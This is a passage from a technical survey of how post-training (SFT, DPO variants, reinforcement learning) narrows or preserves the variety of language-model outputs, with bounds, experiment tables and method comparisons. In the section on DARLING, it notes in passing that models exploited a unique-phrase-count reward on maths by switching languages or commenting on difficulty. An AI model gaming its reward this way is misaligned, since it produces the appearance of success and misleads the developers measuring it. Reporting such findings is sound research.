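The proof has three steps. C is the average of a similarity score between 0 and 1 over pairs of samples, so its values for the model and the population differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of pairs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs. Because the samples in a pair are independent, this divergence is twice the divergence for one sample, so the two values of C differ by at most the square root of the one-sample divergence.

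For the collapsed survey model, KL(people‖model) is 0.24, so the gap is at most 0.49 by the bound. The true gap is 0.22. If training reduced the KL divergence to 0.01, the gap could be at most 0.1, which would put R between 0.67 and 1.33. The SFT loss on fresh data exceeds its minimum by this KL divergence, so a model that gets close to the minimum can't be badly collapsed relative to the population. The converse doesn't hold, since the reversed model has no gap but a KL divergence of 0.46.

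The bound is of little use for long responses, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens, which makes the bound 1.7, although the gap can never exceed 1. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether variety approaches the target for stories and programs.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models on three surveys. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education, and asked the model to choose an answer to an opinion question. They fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers and compared the model's C with the share of respondent pairs in the same group who agreed. They also fine-tuned the models on accepted Python solutions to programming problems, and measured the similarity of two programs by how many edits turn one's structure into the other's. The table gives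 the median R before and after SFT on the full data.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 | 1.64 → 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 | 0.84 → 1.00 |

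Before SFT, three of the four models gave much less varied responses than people on every survey, and SFT closed nearly all of that gap. On programs, the Qwen models were more varied than people before SFT, which narrowed them towards the human level. The pre-SFT figure for the larger Qwen model is weak evidence because only 13.5% of its outputs were valid Python.

The survey models also learned to match people's opinions more closely. The median total variation distance between a model's answers and people's ranged from 0.32 to 0.76 before training and from 0.06 to 0.11 afterward. The ratios remained similar when measured against respondents held out of training, with medians from 1.01 to 1.05.

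SFT on small training sets could make the variety of responses worse, though. The smaller Qwen model began with almost perfect variety on the General Social Survey, but its ratio rose as high as 2.22 on small training sets before coming down with larger ones. With roughly 3,000 examples or more, all twelve pairings of model and survey had a median ratio within 10% of 1, provided that training stopped when held-out loss was lowest.

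### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Survey answers are one letter long, and few developers train an assistant on millions of them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) instead studied an ordinary assistant, using the released training stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One version, Think, reasons at length, while another, Instruct, answers directly, but both went through the same three stages. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

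The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and removed the written reasoning so only final answers counted. They measured variety in wording, meaning and logic (whether responses contradict one another), and estimated the effective number of different responses. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage.

| Version | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
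|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Almost all of Think's drop in variety happened during SFT. Its SFT data held about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models. Instruct's 2.2 million examples came from more sources, and it kept more variety until DPO. Instruct's developers started its SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, so this second round raised variety from 38% to 62% with the same kind of training objective that had lowered it. Karouzos and colleagues point out that some of this recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model on anything new. The two datasets also differ in content, since Instruct's has no reasoning traces and includes examples of calling software tools.

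The measures give conflicting results. On creative writing, Think's variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so it was writing similar stories in different words. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so it could miss the drop in variety of meaning.

Some of the loss of variety was an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct responses, 83% of the narrowing remained on IFEval (the test of explicit constraints), 57% to 64% on mathematics, and less than 10% on HumanEval. The RL-Zero variants gave more varied responses but were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the GSM8K maths problems, while Think solved 93%.

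### One polished response per prompt

The findings are consistent if SFT, given enough data, reproduces the variety in that data, and typical instruction data have little variety. Suppose a dataset records only the most popular answer to each survey question. A model that fits it perfectly always answers "strongly agree". Its variety matches the data exactly, but its ratio compared with people is 3.3, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change that.

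Instruction datasets usually have one response per prompt, often edited into a single helpful style, as in LIMA. One response per prompt can be enough if each is a random pick from what people would write, because the responses to similar prompts together show the model the range. For example, Skobelev and colleagues tested 18,270 combinations of question and group on the General Social Survey. A model trained on 3,000 answers had seen none for at least 15,000 of these combinations, yet the variety in its answers was typically about right. The range may narrow if responses to different prompts also resemble one another, or if the model trains on a small dataset until it has memorised it.

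The most direct test of the number of responses per problem gave a mixed result. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 300 worked solutions to maths problems, either one solution for each of 300 problems or three for each of 100. The table shows results on the hardest problems in MATH-500. Variety is 100 minus Self-BLEU among correct solutions, for problems that the model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts.

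| Training data | Pass@16 | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one solution each | 77.4% | 35.3 |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 77.2% | 32.5 |
| 100 chosen problems, three dissimilar solutions each | 79.3% | 38.2 |

Adding randomly chosen solutions to the same problem didn't help, probably because the solutions were too similar. For 58% of problems in the pool Ju and colleagues drew from, a model judge classified all the solutions as following essentially the same strategy. Dissimilar solutions helped only when the researchers also selected problems that allow several approaches. With randomly chosen problems, training on three dissimilar solutions per problem gave a pass@16 of 77.4%, the same as training on one. On problems that the model nearly always solved, training on the selected problems and solutions gave slightly less variety than training on single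 solutions.

*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. One model trained on 16 different approaches to each of 463 GSM8K questions, and another trained on the same number of examples with only one solution per question. After reinforcement learning, the first model had a higher pass@k at every k, by a relative average of about 7%. However, pass@k measures success, which can increase without the responses becoming more varied.

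There is also evidence that better data can widen the range of responses without a change to the loss. For *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid outputs, such as survey answers from different people, poems in a given form and draws from a random distribution. Each training sequence contains a description of the task followed by many outputs in random order, and the model is trained for one pass with ordinary cross-entropy on the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description to work from, so it gets the lowest expected loss by spreading its probability over everything that fits.

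The tuned models often covered more of the valid outputs than the pretrained models or the developers' instruction-tuned versions, and matched target distributions better. On held-out multiple-choice tasks, they had a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. On individual people's answers to the World Values Survey, the loss for Gemma 3 12B was 1.36 after this training, 1.50 for the pretrained model and 4.10 for the instruction-tuned version. So training with cross-entropy on suitable data doesn't have to narrow a model's range of responses. But the method changes several things at once, including the format and whether the prompt contains earlier outputs, and the instruction-tuned versions had also been through other kinds of post-training.

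None of these experiments isolates the effect of having one polished response per prompt. A proper test could start with ten people's independent responses to each of several thousand open-ended prompts. Researchers would train three copies of a base model for the same number of steps. The first would train on one response per prompt, repeated ten times, the second on all ten responses, and the third on all ten after an editor had rewritten them in one style. The researchers would then compute R for each model against new people's responses to new prompts. If the number of responses matters most, the first model should be much narrower than the other two. If polish matters most, the third should be narrow as well.

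## Training on preferences between groups of responses

A developer who can't collect varied demonstrations may still recognize which of two sets of responses is more varied. Methods that train on rankings or on accepted and rejected groups can't use that judgement directly, because they score each response separately.

### Adding up separate scores

Suppose the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores. For n independent samples from a model p, the expected total is

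n × the sum, over all responses y, of p(y) × r(y)

When each response is scored separately, the expected total score is highest if the model puts all its probability on the best response. If one joke scores 1 and another 0.9, ten copies of the better joke score 10, and five of each score 9.5. If the two jokes tie, every mixture scores the same. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that a model can then put all its probability on one of several equally good responses and still be optimal.

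The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model makes this less extreme. With the penalty, the best model keeps equally good responses in the same proportions as the reference model. But human ratings seldom leave such responses exactly tied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour typical text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log p_ref(y|x)

One study compared the helpfulness ratings of 6,874 pairs of responses from a preference dataset, where both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. Using two base models to measure typicality, it estimated α, the weight of typicality in the ratings, at 0.57 and 0.65. Some of this effect may reflect real quality, since two equally correct responses can differ in clarity. If it is bias, training on the ratings raises the reference probabilities of equally good responses to the power 1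 + α/β, where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With a power of 2, the survey answers' probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 after normalization.

To reward variety, the score must depend on how the responses relate to one another. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) uses the group reward

R = [the average of r(y_i)] + λ × [the average of d(y_i, y_j) over pairs]

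where d measures how dissimilar two responses are. The expected reward is now quadratic in the model's probabilities, so a mixture can be best. With the two jokes above, d = 1 for different jokes and λ = 0.5, the best model tells the better joke 55% of the time.

### From pairs to groups

Wang and colleagues extend DPO to comparisons between groups. They assume that people prefer group G_w to group G_l with probability σ(r(x, G_w) − r(x, G_l)), where r scores a whole group. Following the DPO derivation with groups in place of single responses gives each group an implicit score of

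β × log[p_θ(G|x) / p_ref(G|x)]

The samples are independent, so a group's probability is the product of its members' probabilities. Wang and colleagues take the geometric mean of this product so that group size doesn't affect the score. The group's score is then the average of its members' implicit scores g(y), and the loss for multi-sample DPO (mDPO) is

L_mDPO = the mean, over pairs of groups, of −log σ([average g in G_w] − [average g in G_l])

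mDPO is the same as ordinary DPO when each group contains one response. Unlike Multi-Preference Optimization, mDPO averages logarithms, so it heavily penalizes the model if any response in the preferred group becomes very improbable.

They also extend identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the two scores instead of an ever larger one. With h(y) = log[p_θ(y|x)/p_ref(y|x)] and k responses per group, the loss for one pair of groups is

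L_mIPO = ([average h in G_w] − [average h in G_l] − 1/(2τ))² − (s_w² + s_l²)/k

The constant τ sets the gap. Squaring a noisy average makes the loss too large, and the last term corrects for this, where s_w² and s_l² are the variances of h within the two groups. Wang and colleagues give no such correction for mDPO, but mDPO's bias shrinks as the groups grow.

### What a group's average leaves out

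Suppose we ask a model to call a coin toss twice and want the calls to differ. Preferring {heads, tails} to {heads, heads} requires g(tails) to be higher than g(heads), while preferring it to {tails, tails} requires the opposite, so no scores satisfy both. The group reward r(x, G) at the start of the derivation could express this preference, but it drops out once the group's log-probability becomes a sum over independent samples.

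Information about variety therefore has to come from how the developer builds the groups. If every response has its own softmax score, one mDPO step changes the score of y in proportion to

(the share of G_w that is y) − (the share of G_l that is y)

Suppose a model calls heads on 80% of coin flips, and the developer prefers groups of fair calls to groups sampled from the model. Tails makes up half of the preferred calls and a fifth of the rejected ones, so the average push towards tails is proportional to 0.3. Group size affects the noise but not this average. With single calls, tails is preferred to heads in 40% of pairs, heads is preferred to tails in 10%, and the rest are ties. If each preferred group has one call of each kind and each rejected group has two sampled calls, 64% of comparisons push towards tails and only 4% push away.

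SFT on the preferred calls begins with the same average push, because it raises tails in proportion to its share of the data minus the model's probability, which is again 0.3. SFT also stops in the right place, at 50% tails, whereas mDPO generally doesn't. If the preferred groups are independent draws from a target distribution u, and the rejected groups are independent draws from the reference model, the mDPO loss is lowest when

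p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × [u(y) / p_ref(y)]^(k/β)

With k = 1 and β = 1, this is exactly the target. With k = 2, the model calls tails 80% of the time, and a smaller β raises that share further. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.01 for random integers, with k = 5, so the exponent would be 500. A useful result then depends on stopping training early or on other terms in the loss. Developers could also train in rounds, sampling new rejected groups and resetting the reference model each time, because once the model matches the target, the average gradient at the start of a round is zero.

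Even a model that matches the target draws each sample independently of the others. If it chooses evenly among five genres, five stories will cover all five only 3.8% of the time, and 3.4 on average. Training on groups that always contain every genre doesn't change this, because it shapes only the distribution from which the model draws each story.

### Integers, portraits and stories

For the integer experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 3,000 pairs of groups. The preferred numbers were spread evenly over a short interval and the rejected ones were not. On 100 test prompts, they counted the model with the higher entropy as the winner, and mDPO and mIPO beat DPO and IPO by a large margin. Higher entropy means that the numbers are more spread out, but they could still fall outside the interval.

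They also added an SFT-style log-likelihood term to both losses, because without it the models tended to give numbers outside the requested range. The calculation above suggests why, since without this term the losses don't directly raise or lower the probability of a number that appears in neither group. All the preference methods beat the SFT baseline, but the appendix doesn't specify what data that baseline used, so the result isn't evidence that SFT on evenly spread numbers fails.

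The image experiment gives a clearer comparison with SFT. Wang and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, for portraits of people in 50 occupations. They kept ten of the occupations for testing. For each training occupation, the preferred group had six images, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The rejected images came from the original model. The table shows the Simpson index, which is one minus the collision probability. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

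| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| SFT on the balanced images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, six images per group | 0.353 | 0.516 |

SFT on balanced data beat pairwise DPO on both measures. DPO and mDPO both started from a model already trained with SFT, so DPO reduced the variety that SFT had produced. SFT also accounts for about 85% of mDPO's improvement on each measure. Even mDPO left considerable imbalance, since its gender index of 0.353 corresponds to a split of roughly 77 to 23. The test covered only ten occupations, so the small gap between SFT and DPO is uncertain, but the large gain from SFT is hard to dismiss.

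For fiction, the preferred groups contained stories that Llama 3 8B wrote in five specified genres, and the rejected groups contained stories that Llama 2 7B wrote with no genre specified. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the trained models' stories by genre, then calculated the KL divergence between the resulting distribution and a uniform one.

| Responses per group | DPO and mDPO | IPO and mIPO |
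|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 0.142 | 0.050 |

Training on groups of responses improved results with both losses, though groups of five did slightly worse than groups of three for mDPO. The single-response methods used one story from each set, so their comparisons also contained less text.

### When the labels are already correct

Wang and colleagues also tried group comparisons on ordinary instruction following, to improve quality rather than variety. They labeled every group from Llama 3 70B as better than every group from the 8B model without checking individual responses, so many single comparisons were wrong. Averaging over a group reduces such errors. If the larger model gives the better response 70% of the time and quality is normally distributed, its average over five responses beats the smaller model's 88% of the time.

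With these labels, larger groups generally produced better models. The researchers then had GPT-4o label the pairs of groups on a fifth of the data, to simulate labels without noise. Groups of two produced slightly better models than single responses, but group comparisons had no clear advantage overall. In this test, the benefit of groups came from averaging out labelling errors. This is consistent with the loss, which treats a group as an average of separate scores.

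### Rare but good responses as winners

Lanchantin and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss and change which responses it compares. Their method, DivPO, samples many responses to a prompt and scores them with a reward model. The chosen response is the most unusual one among those close to the top score, and the rejected response is the least unusual one among those close to the bottom. DivPO can measure unusualness by low probability under the model, rare words or a model judge's rating.

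In the four-candidate example, suppose A and B count as good and C and D as poor. DPO on the best and worst responses would compare A with D. DivPO with the probability measure compares A, the rarer good response, with C, the more common poor one. If B were rarer than A, B would be the winner.

In their first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Every output in the correct format was equally good, so DivPO chose between valid outputs by rarity alone. Some extra pairs were included to teach the format. The table shows the number of different values as a share of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes, for 10,000 samples. "Online" means the model produced new training responses as it learned. The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure rarity.

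| Training | Different values | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| SFT on valid outputs | 17.4% | 99.6% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The first two rows make SFT look worse than it was because the untrained model had fewer than half as many valid outputs, and repeats are less common in a smaller sample. In absolute numbers, SFT raised the average number of different values per attribute from about 1,100 to about 1,700. Online DPO lowered it to about 850, and online DivPO raised it to about 5,400.

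Online training probably helps DivPO because the selection corrects itself. As a rare name becomes common, DivPO stops selecting it as the preferred response and selects other names instead. Online DPO has no such correction, so its preferred responses keep coming from those the model already tends to produce.

In a second test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. One version of DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, with a reward 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 DPO responses used 31 different words and 16 DivPO responses used 58, with the same average reward. The developer sets this trade-off by choosing how far below the best score a winning response may fall.

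### Rewarding quality and novelty together

Reinforcement learning can instead put novelty into the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method DARLING. It samples a group of responses and gives each one the reward

quality × (the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning)

A classifier trained on human judgements decides whether two responses are equivalent. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun on "bug", each gets two-thirds of its quality score, while the other two keep their full scores. A response that the model gives too often therefore receives a lower reward, so the reward can favour a mixture of responses even though the model samples each one independently.

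The comparison method, GRPO, makes responses more likely if they score above their group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group, which DARLING does not do. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including versions that separate the effects of the two changes. The last column shows the number of responses with different meanings on the NoveltyBench test.

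| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Different responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Quality × novelty, dividing by the spread | 51.6% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

GRPO more than halved the variety, while DARLING preserved it and won more comparisons. About 60% of DARLING's lead in win rate over GRPO could come from no longer dividing by the spread. That change alone did little to preserve variety, so the novelty term is mostly responsible for preserving it.

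Adding quality and novelty, once they were on the same scale, worked nearly as well as multiplying them. Replacing the classifier with a count of unique four-word phrases gave a similar win rate but only 3.59 different responses. On maths problems, models exploited the phrase count by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

Using a classifier for maths solutions, DARLING trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to a pass@1 of 26.9% and a pass@128 of 61.0%, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% under GRPO. The earlier pass@N methods often improved results at large N but reduced single-attempt accuracy. DARLING improved both here, perhaps because wrong answers have a quality of zero and so receive no reward for being unusual.

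Other methods divide the credit differently. *SetPO* (2026) describes adding a term to each response's usual training signal for how much that response contributes to the group's diversity. *Poly-EPO* (2026) describes an approach in which all the responses in a set share one reward. *SPIRAL* (2026) gives one such reward, which multiplies the set's average quality by its diversity. For images, *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) scores a set by its best image for each perceived gender and race category, so different images earn credit for different categories. All these rewards depend on the set as a whole, but the trained model still generates each response independently.

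### Several candidates in one response

A model can coordinate its candidates if it writes them all in one response. As *Gacha Decoding* (2026) explains, earlier items in a list remain in the context while the model writes later ones, so it can avoid repeating them. The probability of the list is

p(y₁, …, y_k | x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_k|x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})

Each factor here depends on the earlier candidates, whereas the factors in mDPO's product do not. The whole list is a single target, so ordinary SFT can train on it. Suppose every target names the five genres once, in random order. A model that writes the list in sequence can reach a loss of log 120, or 4.79, while one that draws each genre independently can't get below 5 × log 5, or 8.05, because it doesn't take the earlier genres into account.

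Zhang and colleagues use such lists without further training. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks a model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. They argue that a model whose samples have collapsed gives its most typical joke when asked for one, but gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one response at a time.

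Human raters compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list gave almost all the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities mattered more. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The figures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were 92.4% and 89.3%. So the list may be the more dependable part of the method.

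Zhang and colleagues also tracked the variety of poems written by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 through post-training. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, its score stayed at about 30%, so a different prompt could still produce much of the variety that seemed lost.

Quality falls when lists of responses get too long, so Zhang and colleagues collected 30 creative responses in batches of five, but separate batches can still repeat one another. Plain lists and the basic version of verbalized sampling also lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

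Reinforcement learning can train a model to write better lists. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) rewards a response for the number of correct answers in its list and adds a separate reward for keeping the answers distinct. When a question has only one correct answer, the correctness reward records whether any answer in the list is right, as pass@N does for independent samples. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) also has the model output a set of responses, for tasks where each response gets several scores and users may weight those scores differently.

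More varied lists can also improve the data for ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 maths problems, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small Qwen models on the solutions. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before training. It fell to 30.6% after SFT on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and to 36.1% with verbalized sampling. A version that asked for further batches in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier problems, reached 37.5%.
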